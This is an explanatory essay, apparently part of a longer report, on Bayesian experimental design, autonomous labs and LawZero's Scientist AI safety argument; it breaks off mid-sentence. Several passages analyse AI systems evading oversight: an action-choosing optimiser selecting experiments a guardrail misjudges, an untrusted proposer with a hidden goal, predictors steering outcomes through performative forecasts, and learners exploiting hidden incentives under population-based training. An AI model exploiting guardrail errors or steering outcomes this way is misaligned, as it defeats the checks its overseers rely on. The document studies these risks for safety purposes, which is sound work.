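Bayesian experimental design ranks possible experiments by how much each should reduce uncertainty. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 to measure this with information theory, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of one bit, and a question with a certain answer has none. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the expected information gain of an experiment as the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

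expected gain = H(θ) − average over results y of H(θ | y).

Here θ is whatever the scientist wants to learn, and the average weights each result by its probability under the current model.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, so the entropy is one bit. A test that is right 90% of the time leaves odds of 9 to 1 whichever way it comes out. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. A test that is right 60% of the time leaves 0.97 bits, a gain of 0.03. A majority vote of about 40 of these weaker tests would be right 90% of the time.

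The scaffold could calculate expected information gain with a memoryless predictor. It would query the predictor for the probability of each possible result, then for the probability of each hypothesis given that result, and ordinary code would compute the gain. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain as an example of what a fully autonomous scientific agent would maximise.

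The calculation goes wrong if the predictor lacks the latest results. In the enzyme example, one compound in ten is a blocker, and testing a new compound is worth 0.14 bits. A second test is worth 0.35 bits if the first was positive, because the compound's status is now much more uncertain, but only 0.02 bits if the first was negative. A frozen predictor without the first-round results would value all three tests at 0.14 bits, so it would not favor retesting the compound that tested positive over the one that tested negative.

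### Ten tests or 1,500

Suppose a chemist can test a catalyst at 1,024 temperature settings and wants the lowest one that works. The catalyst fails at every setting below that one and works at every setting above it. If the tests make no errors, the chemist can try the middle setting, discard half the range, and repeat. Each test gives exactly one bit of information, so ten tests find the setting.

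Now suppose the chemist has to learn from settings that somebody else picked at random. The chemist can identify the lowest working setting only once the data include both it and the setting just below it. On average, it takes 512 random draws to hit one of these and another 1,024 to hit the other, or about 1,500 in all. If no setting is repeated, the average falls to about 680. Random tests narrow the range sooner than that, typically to about 20 candidate settings after 100 tests, but six chosen tests leave only 16.

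Laboratories often run tests in parallel, which loses some of this advantage because no test in a batch can be chosen using the results of the others. A batch of three tests can cut the range into quarters, and a batch of 31 can cut it into 32 parts.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

If a predictor could learn of new results only through retraining, each version could guide one round of tests. With monthly retraining, testing one setting at a time would take ten months, while testing two batches of 31 would take two months but require six times as many tests. If the scaffold puts results in the query, the predictor can use them without retraining. In this example it needs only the highest setting known to fail and the lowest known to work.

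With noisy tests that are each right 90% of the time, plain halving finds the correct setting only 35% of the time, because one wrong result permanently rules it out. *Active Learning* (2020) also warns that binary search does badly with even a little observation noise. A better method keeps a probability for every setting and repeats doubtful tests. Each test provides at most 0.53 bits, so gaining all ten bits takes at least 19 tests on average. If tests are right only 60% of the time, the average is at least 344.

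Noise also affects passively collected data, so choosing experiments can still have an advantage when results are noisy. According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), the advantage for learning thresholds stays nearly exponential if the error rate is well below 50% everywhere, but shrinks if the error rate approaches 50% near the threshold. *Activized Learning* (2011) explains that guarantees based only on the overall noise rate can establish at most a constant-factor saving.

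The gain from choosing experiments also depends on the shape of the problem. If the catalyst works only in a narrow window of temperatures, a failed test rules out that setting and little else. If the window is a single setting, the chemist needs about 512 tests on average, in any order that avoids repeats. In the 2014 analysis, choosing the data gives almost no improvement for such narrow windows, even without noise.

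One remedy for noise is to stop testing cases that nobody can settle. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) developed algorithms that can decline to classify uncertain cases for a controlled penalty, and showed that they recover exponential savings without assuming low noise. A predictor that returns probabilities could abstain in a similar way by answering close to 50% near the threshold, as long as that answer doesn't lead the scaffold to keep testing there.

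### Planning several steps ahead

Choosing the best next experiment every time doesn't always give the best series. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cutting a line into three equal pieces with two cuts. Someone who thinks only of the next cut puts it in the middle, and then no second cut can make the pieces equal. The best plan is to cut at one third and two thirds.

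Foster and colleagues trained a network to plan ahead by simulating whole series of experiments and maximising the total information gained. In use, the network takes all the earlier designs and results as input and returns the next design. Its weights stay fixed during the experiment, so it works much like a stateless predictor whose scaffold supplies the full history with each query.

Their main test was to locate two hidden sources with 30 measurements of signal strength. The network gained at least 10.9 nats of information, compared with 8.8 for a plan fixed in advance and 8.3 for random measurements. A conventional method that recalculated its posterior after every result gained about as much as the fixed plan. It took about two and a half hours to choose the 30 measurements, and the network took a twentieth of a second. Foster and colleagues suggest that the conventional method suffered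 from errors in its approximate posteriors and from looking only one step ahead.

Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026), in *TestBED*, compared this method with its successors on eight simulated tasks, giving each method 12 hours of training on the same hardware. The table shows lower bounds on the information gained, in nats, for five of the tasks.

| What the experiments measure | Random choice | Optimised fixed plan | Best adaptive policy |
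|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of two hidden sources | 8.3 | 8.9 | 18.6 |
| How a person values money now against money later | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| How an enzyme's speed depends on concentration | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| How a drug moves through the body | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| The motion of a double pendulum | 8.5 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

On the hidden sources, the best policy gained almost 10 nats more than the fixed plan, which typically narrows the remaining possibilities by another factor of 16,000. On the enzyme and drug tasks, a good plan made in advance gained nearly all the available information, so a predictor that learned nothing during the experiment would have lost very little. On the double pendulum, the trained policy did worse than the fixed plan. An ideal adaptive policy can never do worse, because it can ignore the results, so the shortfall must come from training.

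Leaving a small detail out of the network's input can make it perform much worse. When Kerrigan and colleagues removed the input that indicates how far the series has progressed, the 2021 method's score on the hidden sources fell from 14.3 to 5.7 nats, worse than random measurement. A scaffold would need to supply details like this with every query.

Other successors add flexibility during the experiment. *Step-DAD* (2025) trains a policy beforehand and then refines it as results arrive. The Scientist AI design rules out this kind of change to the weights during use. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) reports that a leading trained policy often does poorly under strict constraints, and it plans during the experiment instead. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) is closer to what a frozen predictor could do.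 Its policy takes in extra knowledge at run time, and a learned filter estimates how reliable that knowledge is.

Language models need training for this too. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon et al., 2026) cites evidence that such models respond little to experimental feedback and rely on prior beliefs. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues trained a model on the game Twenty Questions, rewarding it for questions with a high expected information gain. A separate, larger model estimated the probability of each answer, so the trained model did not grade its own questions. The trained model improved on unfamiliar categories and on Medi-Q, a benchmark of doctor-patient conversations.

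All these methods depend on the model that predicts the results. Rainforth and colleagues note that simple heuristics can work better when nobody can build an accurate model. Suppose a synthesis fails on humid days, but every theory the predictor can represent assumes that humidity has no effect. The expected information gain of testing humidity is then zero, so the system would never choose the experiment that could expose its mistake. With frozen weights, the mistake lasts until the next retraining, and possibly longer, because the new training data would still lack humidity tests. Laboratories can guard against this by reserving some runs for conditions that people choose or that software picks at random.

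### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In 2004 Ross King and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their robot scientist was competitive with people at choosing yeast experiments, and that its choices cost about a hundredth as much as random ones. Their later robot, Adam, proposed and tested 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes, and its data supported 12 that had no previous evidence. In 2015 Eve, a successor built to search for drugs, found that a compound once investigated as a cancer treatment blocks an enzyme of a malaria parasite.

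CAMEO, a materials system from 2020, controlled an X-ray instrument to search a library of 177 mixtures of three elements. It found a new material for optical switches in 19 measurement cycles, which took about 10 hours. Measuring the whole library would have taken an estimated 90 hours.

The best-known dispute concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Networks trained on published recipes supplied the successful recipes for 35 of them, and only six came from recipes that the system revised after failures. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They said that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with a less orderly arrangement of atoms, which the automated X-ray analysis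 had misread. A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, accepted that a person could analyse the data better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. In a closed loop, such a misreading can also lead to poorly chosen experiments, because the system treats the result as true when it decides what to try next.

In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 111 studies of such systems and found that only 40% had tried to measure how much the systems save. Their main metric, the acceleration factor, divides the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a given performance by the number the system needs. The median was six, and it tended to rise with the number of variables the system could adjust. One study of 2,121 catalysts reported savings of up to 20-fold.

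These figures probably overstate how much the machines help. Most of the benchmarks replay data from finished experiments, and the usual baseline is random sampling, which few experienced chemists would use. Most also measure how fast a system finds a good material, which is a narrower goal than learning why the material is good.

Recent results are more modest. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), two strategies that used crystal structure information reached values 1.8 and 2 times those of random sampling after 100 rounds. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a chemical analysis instrument to compare reagents for making a dye. In a replay of the stored data, the agent measured the best condition at about its seventh injection, compared with an average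 of 14.5 injections for a random order.

*设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Google has tested an agent that designs molecules and runs experiments with a liquid-handling robot. In a screen involving the muscle protein myoglobin, the agent classed a molecule as an improvement, but control experiments showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The agent then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have rebuilt Eve with language models and automated reasoning to study yeast.

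The systems differ in what they update and how closely people control them.

| System | What new results change | When | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | The hypotheses still in contention | After each set of experiments | Restock supplies and remove waste |
| CAMEO | A small statistical model of the library | After each measurement | Watch, and advise if they wish |
| A-Lab | A database of observed reactions | After failed recipes | Choose the targets |
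| Aspuru-Guzik's agent | The agent's reading of the data | During the campaign | Set limits for the whole campaign |
| Google's agent | Its design rules | After each round | Review sequences, check plans and supervise the robot |
| Rebuilt Eve | Its stored knowledge of yeast | After each cycle | Intervene as little as possible |

CAMEO and A-Lab both kept up with their experiments without retraining a large network. A-Lab is especially close to a frozen predictor with an external store, since its recipe networks stayed the same while its database of reactions grew. This design suits fast loops, where a measurement may take minutes and a large network cannot be retrained between measurements.

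Experiments in biology and medicine are often much slower. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the evidence for closed loops in biomedicine "still often anecdotal" and notes that each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. If a round of mouse experiments takes six months, developers could retrain the predictor between rounds without delaying the project, so frozen weights would be only a minor disadvantage.

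## When does a predictor in a loop with a laboratory become an agent?

A predictor and a laboratory together become an agent when software uses the predictions to choose experiments and the results to choose the next ones. The predictor itself can remain memoryless. Being an agent does not in itself make the loop dangerous, because people can read its aim in the code. A goal that nobody wrote down is a greater worry, and could come from how developers select predictors or from forecasts influencing the events they describe.

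### Three rounds of a loop

Suppose the scaffold searches the enzyme library from the earlier examples with the same test. It uses a memoryless predictor to work out the expected information gain of each possible experiment, then runs the one with the highest gain, choosing the lowest-numbered compound in a tie. The laboratory adds each result to a log, and the scaffold includes the log in every later query.

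| Round | Log at the start | Probability that compound 1 is a blocker | Gain from testing compound 1 | Gain from testing compound 2 | Result of the chosen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 10% | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | Positive |
| 2 | One positive | 33% | 0.35 bits | 0.14 bits | Positive |
| 3 | Two positives | 69% | 0.35 bits | 0.14 bits | Negative |

The scaffold tests compound 1 all three times, and the last result lowers its probability to 22%. If the first test had been negative, the scaffold would have moved on to compound 2.

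Each choice therefore depends on everything in the log. Researchers call a rule that maps past observations to the next action a policy, and this one can be written as

next experiment = the experiment with the highest expected gain, given the dataset.

The policy's memory is the dataset. If someone deleted it, the scaffold would go back to round one, though the predictor would be unchanged. Adding the results to the training data instead of to the query gives the same policy with longer gaps between rounds.

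How much a predictor in a loop with a laboratory counts as an agent depends on the definition. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) calls a system agentic if it reaches its goals robustly, despite chance and even opponents, and treats agency as a matter of degree. In the paper's example, the game of Go, if one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability of about 10^−200. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability gives an agency score of about 664 bits.

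By the same measure, the ten-test catalyst search in the previous section scores about 13.5 bits, because a set of ten tests at random settings would find the answer about once in 11,600 tries. Fifty such searches in a row would score about as high as winning at Go. A busy and harmless laboratory can score highly because the score reflects how hard a goal is to reach by luck, while the danger depends on what the goal is.

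### Where a goal can enter

A selection rule that maximizes expected information gain takes no account of harm. Suppose one experiment offers 0.53 bits and has a 1% chance of releasing a toxic gas, while a safe one offers 0.50 bits. The rule selects the first. Developers could subtract a penalty of λ times the probability of harm, but this changes the choice only if λ is more than 3 bits per accident. Somebody has to set λ, and also decide what the experiments are meant to teach, since learning how a virus spreads is a different aim from learning how to block it.

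The list of candidate experiments is harder to audit than the rule for choosing among them. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to take proposals from an untrusted agentic model, with the guardrail checking them. If that model has a hidden goal and every experiment it proposes serves that goal, then so does the most informative one.

People who approve experiments have long had goals too, such as supporting their own theory or publishing quickly. These goals become a problem for the predictor if developers later train it on which proposals people approved, because that training would reward persuasive answers.

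The predictor's errors can also act like a goal, because a rule that picks the highest-scoring experiment tends to select the predictor's mistakes. Suppose a scaffold considers 1,000 experiments, of which 50 are dangerous, and the guardrail misses each dangerous one independently with probability 2%. If the scaffold chose at random from those that passed, it would run a dangerous experiment about 0.1% of the time. But information gain favours experiments with uncertain results, and the guardrail may be least reliable on these. In the worst case, the rule picks a missed dangerous experiment whenever there is one, so the scaffold would run a dangerous experiment about 64% of the time.

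### When a forecast changes the result

Even a predictor with no goal can influence the outcomes it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that do this performative. They define a predictor as performatively stable if it is calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people act on its predictions. Retraining such a predictor on those outcomes leaves it unchanged.

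Suppose a laboratory assigns its best chemists to the syntheses that look most promising. A synthesis succeeds 30% of the time without a forecast, and a published forecast of q raises the success rate to 0.3 + 0.5q. The first version of the predictor, trained on old data, forecasts 30%, and the synthesis succeeds 45% of the time. If developers train each new version on the latest results, the forecasts go from 30% to 45%, 52.5% and 56%, and settle at 60%, where they match the actual success rate. They settle because each extra point in the forecast adds only half a point to the success rate. Perdomo and colleagues worked out general conditions under which retraining converges in this way.

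Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate if people acted on it. Suppose a laboratory funds a synthesis only if the forecast chance of success is at least 50%, and that funded projects succeed 70% of the time and unfunded ones 20%. Forecasts of 70% and 20% would both be accurate, so accuracy can't decide between them. Whoever or whatever chooses the forecast also decides whether the project is funded. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to bring about a particular outcome. In this example, a predictor required only to be accurate could still choose its forecast to bring about a particular outcome.

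A predictor's answers can also return as training data. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a proof that retraining generative models partly on their own output converges if that output makes up a small enough share of the new data. Converged models have stopped changing, but they aren't necessarily good.

### When easier data earns a reward

Developers who judge predictors by their errors after release could also end up, after many rounds of selection, with a predictor that steers laboratories towards routine experiments, although nobody asked for that. Suppose two versions predict equally well, with an average loss of 0.2 nats on routine experiments and 0.6 on novel ones. Version A leads a laboratory to make half its experiments novel, so its average loss is 0.4. Version B slightly understates the value of novel experiments, so the laboratory makes only a tenth of its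 experiments novel, and the average loss is 0.24. Developers who keep the version with the smaller loss will keep B, although it predicts no better.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when learning systems exploit this kind of opportunity. It calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, and looks for changes in training that would reveal it.

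In the first test, a learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Doing this added about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and removed the other number's variance from the error in the next. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did it.

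Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often adopted the trick, even though error was measured the same way. The selection step took into account later benefits that each learner's own training left out.

The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner played against its own previous move. Defecting raised its score by half a point immediately and lowered it by a full point in the next round. The learners' objective counted only the current round, so they should always have defected, and with ordinary training they did. Population-based training again led many of them to cooperate.

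Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each move's value, failed this test even without selection between learners, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, and so it overestimated the value of cooperating. A one-step objective therefore does not guarantee one-step behaviour.

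Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any later benefit from changing an environment goes to another learner. In both tests this brought the behaviour down to near its normal level, although in one setting with ten learners cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners with more than about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners could not find a way to gain from shifting readers' interests.

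These learners were tiny, and some had only one or two adjustable numbers. The experiments show which training arrangements expose an incentive, but not how often a large scientific predictor would find it. Choosing between releases by their performance in real laboratories is the same kind of outer selection, with far fewer rounds.

### LawZero's answer

LawZero's design relies on consequence-invariant training to block both routes. New laboratory results are used only in a later training run, and developers compare versions only on fixed data. Versions A and B would therefore be tested on the same old experiments, and B would lose its advantage.

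Bengio adds that even with real feedback blocked, a predictor could learn to anticipate how its biased answers would make later ones easier to get right, so training must not reward this either. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one option, splitting the training loss in two. One part scores explanations of the recorded data. The other scores predictions about the future and cannot change the explanations. Training then favors a belief about chemistry for how well it explains past results, regardless of its effect on future ones.

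The predictor also has to treat its own released answers as interventions. Suppose a log shows that the predictor gave a synthesis a 90% chance of success. This is evidence that the chemistry looked good. If someone overrode the software and set the published forecast to 90%, the forecast would not be evidence about the chemistry, but it could still change which chemists work on the project. Statisticians write the second case as do(forecast = 90%). In the 2026 design, such a statement in a query may change the probabilities the predictor assigns to future events but not to past ones.

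This gives the scaffold a consistency test for a forecast q:

q = Q(y | x, do(released forecast = q)).

In the staffing example, the test gives 60% immediately, without several rounds of retraining. In the funding example, both 70% and 20% pass, and the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. The scaffold is still choosing between outcomes in the world, but people can read the rule it uses.

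Sometimes no forecast can match the risk that results from publishing it. Suppose a laboratory installs shielding only if the published risk of an accident is at least 50%, and the shielding cuts the risk from 60% to 5%. Any published number would then be wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can release the forecast with the smallest mismatch. Here that is a number just below 50%, which is about 10 points too low and leaves the laboratory without shielding. A forecast of exactly 50% would be 45 points too high but would prevent most accidents. The guardrail would not block the lower number if releasing nothing also meant no shielding, because it checks only for added risk. The scaffold's rules may take predicted harm into account, but somebody has to decide whether reducing harm takes priority over consistency.

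The design also includes a mathematical condition on training, which the paper illustrates with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the direction. A predictor that meets the condition cannot drive the number towards +10 from both sides, because any pull towards +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10. It can still drive the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The laboratory equivalent might be a pull towards finding no effect, and the paper acknowledges that the condition does not prevent a pull towards symmetrical targets like this.

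These measures concern the predictor. Bengio and colleagues say their 2026 argument does not cover "the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the SAI Predictor" (SAI stands for Scientist AI). They also state that a system "may thus be agentic even if the Predictor Q is not". A closed loop that picks its own experiments is such a system, so their theorem does not show that it is safe.

### Is a predictor that ignores its influence less accurate?

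Critics have objected that people consult a predictor in order to act, so a predictor that leaves out the effects of its own forecasts must be wrong about the world it is in. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) gives this objection a formal basis. It shows that a predictor of what would happen without any deployed forecast does not minimise the error measured after deployment. In the staffing example, that predictor gives the synthesis a 30% chance of success, but it succeeds 45% of the time, which adds 0.05 nats of error per forecast. That is nearly as much as the outdated forecast added in the earlier synthesis example.

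In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking about a world in which the AI has no influence. The objection applies to this suggestion because a forecast that directs money or staff does have influence, so the answer would describe the wrong world.

The 2026 version replies that the predictor can model the effects of releasing an answer without being rewarded for them during training. This meets the objection in principle, but in practice the predictor would need data on how people respond to its forecasts, and early datasets will contain few examples. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is untested whether what the predictor learns from these toy cases would carry over to a funding committee.

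*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique published online, argues that actively seeking information tends to be the best way to do science, so systems that cannot do it will fall behind those that can. It adds that passive data cannot reveal causes without further assumptions, because A and B may be correlated when A causes B, when B causes A, or when both have a common cause. One reader replied that some assumptions are easy to come by, for instance that causes generally come before their effects.

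The critic's point about causes is strong against a predictor trained only on passive observations. It is weaker here because D_n would include the results of many experiments, in which people intervened, and the scaffold can order new ones. The critic's argument is therefore mainly a reason to build the loop, which reintroduces agency.

### How far Bengio accepts agency

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, says the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI had been that the world wants agents and it isn't one. Bengio said in the interview that he had focused too much on the non-agentic predictor when presenting the idea. He now embraces the move to agents, and the next step in the research programme, after the guardrail, is an agent built on the same principles.

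A few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent. The code queries the predictor for the probability that each action will achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then chooses among the actions. A scaffold that does this for 1,000 experiments and runs the best one is already an agent.

Bengio thinks the main danger is training the system that chooses actions separately from the guardrail. A capable enough system can find proposals that the guardrail misjudges, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. This is the 64% case above, made worse because the system learns where the guardrail makes mistakes. Bengio proposes using one network for both jobs and estimating how reliable each of its answers is, so that training does not push the choice of actions into areas where the guardrail's judgments are uncertain.

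He said that similar mathematics could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor. The paper that followed in July covers only the predictor and leaves safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work. Until such a safety case appears, the safety of a closed loop depends on ordinary precautions in the scaffold.

### What safeguards cost in speed

The catalyst search from the previous section, with its 1,024 temperature settings, gives a rough comparison. Suppose each test takes half an hour, the laboratory can run 31 tests at once, and a person takes two hours to respond to a request. The fully automatic search needs ten tests, which take five hours in total.

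| Safeguard | Tests | Time | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person chooses each test from a list | About 10 | 25 hours | The person's attention, ten times |
| Two fixed batches of 31, no approval | 62 | 1 hour | Six times the materials |
| Two fixed batches, a person approves each | 62 | 5 hours | Six times the materials |
| Each test chosen only for its immediate gain | 10 | 5 hours | None here |
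| No tests in the hottest quarter of the range | About 10 | 5 hours | No exact answer in one case out of four |

Having a person choose the next experiment mostly adds waiting time. If the chemist picks a test that splits the remaining settings 40 to 60 instead of in half, it still yields 0.97 bits of information instead of 1. The delay matters in fast loops such as the materials system CAMEO, which would have needed about 48 hours instead of 10 if each of its 19 cycles had included a two-hour wait. The same wait would be negligible in a mouse study that takes six months per round. How well human choice protects against bad experiments depends on whether the person can recognise one and whether the list of options contains a good one.

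Fixed batches shorten the chain of feedback. In the catalyst search, the policy makes two choices instead of ten, and the first uses no results. If the laboratory has enough equipment, this is faster than the automatic search but uses more materials. With a single instrument, the same 62 tests would take 31 hours. The disadvantage of fixed batches also depends on the problem. In the simulated tasks described earlier, a fixed plan did about as well as an adaptive policy on some problems and far worse on others.

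In the catalyst search, a one-step objective works as well as planning ahead, because halving the range is both the best next step and the best plan. It does worse when an early experiment is useful only later, as in cutting a line into three equal parts. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest pairing a one-step objective with a ban on selecting predictors or selection rules by their long-run success, because such selection can bring back the longer horizon that the objective left out.

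Harm limits slow a loop only when they block an experiment, but a limit on each experiment can allow too much risk over a long series. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small, acceptable increases in the log-odds of harm could add up. Suppose the limit is 0.01 per experiment. If the increases add up, 1,000 experiments at the limit would add 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. Capping the total increase at 0.5 would prevent this, but after 50 such experiments the laboratory would have to stop or choose safer ones.

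The guardrail's comparison with releasing nothing also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is true for most proposed experiments but not for an overheating reactor. In that case the scaffold needs a safe default action, such as shutting the reactor down, for when the guardrail withholds an answer.

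## Does a safety argument for one trained version cover the next?

A safety argument for one trained version does not by itself cover the next. The theorem at the centre of LawZero's 2026 safety argument covers one training run on one fixed dataset, so developers have to justify its assumptions again for each new version. Much of the reasoning carries over if they repeat the same procedure from new random weights, but far less does if they continue training the old weights or choose which versions to keep based on how well they performed in use. Even if every version meets the assumptions, small risks add up over many versions.

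### What the theorem bounds

Developers first choose a harmful event H, such as a release of toxic gas. They then set a limit A_safe on how much the system may raise the log-odds of H over a whole deployment, compared with a system that withholds every answer. A predictor Q is dangerous if, with its guardrail in place, the increase a_H(Q) exceeds A_safe.

Suppose the chance of a gas release is 1 in 10,000 if the system never answers and 3 in 10,000 if it does. The odds triple, so the log-odds rise by ln 3, or about 1.1. This exceeds a limit of 0.5, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 1.65, so the predictor counts as dangerous. The definition takes its probabilities from the posterior P_n, so "dangerous" means dangerous according to the evidence in D_n.

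The theorem also requires a way to compare predictors of similar quality, because a random network is harmless largely because it is incompetent, which shows little about a competent one. The training loss measures how far a predictor disagrees with P_n overall, and it is zero only for a perfect match. A loss band is a narrow range of that loss, say 0.1 to 0.2, so all the predictors within it are about equally inaccurate. The question is how many of them have errors in the particular pattern that lets H happen.

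An earlier section described the theorem's two numbers in words. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply it. For every training step t, Theorem 5.26 states that

probability that Q_t is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof uses a weighted average. Suppose there are two bands, with 2 dangerous predictors per million in one and 5 per million in the other, and training can raise either share at most fourfold. If 10% of training runs are in the first band at step t and 90% are in the second, the overall share is at most 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.8 per million. The theorem treats every run as if it were in the worst band, which gives a bound of 4 × 5 = 20 per million.

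### Consequence-invariance as a symmetry

The case for a small C_bad rests mainly on consequence-invariant training. The 2026 paper turns the rule against rewarding consequences into a mathematical symmetry. Suppose a laboratory will toss a fair coin next month to choose between its left and right incubators, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes the two. A shuffle, σ, swaps "left" and "right" in every statement about the future, including statements about the predictor's released answers, and leaves the past alone. The shuffle is allowed because the prior gives each future the same probability as its swapped counterpart. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the swapped one. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every allowed shuffle,

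probability of an update from σQ to σQ′ = probability of an update from Q to Q′.

A training rule that rewarded Q because Q's answers led the laboratory to the left incubator would violate this equation, because it would favor Q over σQ although the two are equally accurate.

The paper requires this symmetry of the training process, not the trained predictor, because an imperfect network will have some lopsided errors by chance. The symmetry doesn't apply to future events that the past already determines, since no allowed shuffle can move them. Bengio and colleagues leave for future work the exact relationship between the equation and the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

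### What is proved and what is assumed

LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The table's first two columns follow the paper, and the third is an inference about what happens when the dataset grows from D_n to D_n'.

| Part of the argument | Standing in the paper | Effect of a larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The bound, given a value of C_bad | Proved | None |
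| The posterior treats shuffled futures alike | Proved | Still true, but with fewer allowed shuffles |
| R_shell is small | Argued from the rarity of coordinated errors | The loss bands and the set of dangerous predictors both change |
| C_bad is small | Argued from consequence-invariant training | The new run has its own value |
| The guarded posterior is itself safe | Assumed | The posterior changes, so the check has to be repeated |
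| Nobody chose the data to bring about an outcome | Assumed | The data may include effects of earlier answers |

The fifth row, a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe, is a separate condition. It requires that an ideal predictor, one that matched the posterior exactly, stay within the limit when used with the guardrail. Otherwise, accurate training would produce a dangerous predictor, and nearly every predictor in the lowest loss band would be dangerous. The guardrail's limit on each answer does not guarantee this condition, since small increases can add up across answers. Developers have to check or assume it for each harmful event and each way of using the system.

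### What changes with new records

Suppose D_n contains no sign that a common solvent gives off toxic gas in humid conditions. According to P_n, the predictor's answers raise the chance of a gas release from 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000, an increase of 0.18 in the log-odds. Then a laboratory has an accident and publishes a report. According to the new posterior, the same answers raise the chance to 3 in 10,000. The predictor now exceeds the limit of 0.5, although its weights have not changed.

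A new dataset can therefore overturn the safety argument for the old version too. With frozen weights, the old guardrail will keep underestimating the hazard unless the scaffold adds the accident report to every relevant query. New records can also lower the posterior's risk estimate. If a faulty sensor produced fifty reassuring measurements and nothing in the data revealed the fault, the estimate would be too low, and training would reproduce the error.

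The neutrality of the data also needs a new argument, because the old version's answers may have influenced the new records. This matters for theories in the posterior that contain hidden agendas. The prior penalizes these theories for their extra length, and Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that they also don't predict the data any better. That second argument weakens if an earlier version had a hidden goal. A theory that included the goal might predict 1,000 of that version's logged answers better by 0.01 bits each, for a total of 10 bits, which would cancel the penalty for 10 bits of extra description.

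The 2026 paper replies that a posterior can describe a malicious agent without being one, just as a detective can describe a thief. If the evidence pointed to such an agent, an honest predictor would give that agent's harmful acts a high probability, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply depends on the new network being close to the new posterior, which the rest of the argument has to establish.

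### Why a warm start weakens the argument

The claim that dangerous predictors are rare applies to networks with random weights. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's overview of the design, calls such a network a "non-agentic starting point". A persistent goal requires many coordinated choices, which are unlikely to arise by chance.

The formal paper doesn't work out what happens if a predictor starts from its own predecessor, but the theorem allows an estimate. In a warm start, the networks that the previous run might have produced replace the random ones. The share of dangerous networks among them could already be as high as C_bad × R_shell in any band. Suppose, generously, that the new records change neither the loss nor which predictors count as dangerous. The second run can multiply the share by C_bad again, so after k runs in a chain the limit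 is

C_bad^k × R_shell.

The illustrative figures from an earlier section were one dangerous predictor in a trillion and a thousandfold increase from training. With those figures, the limits are

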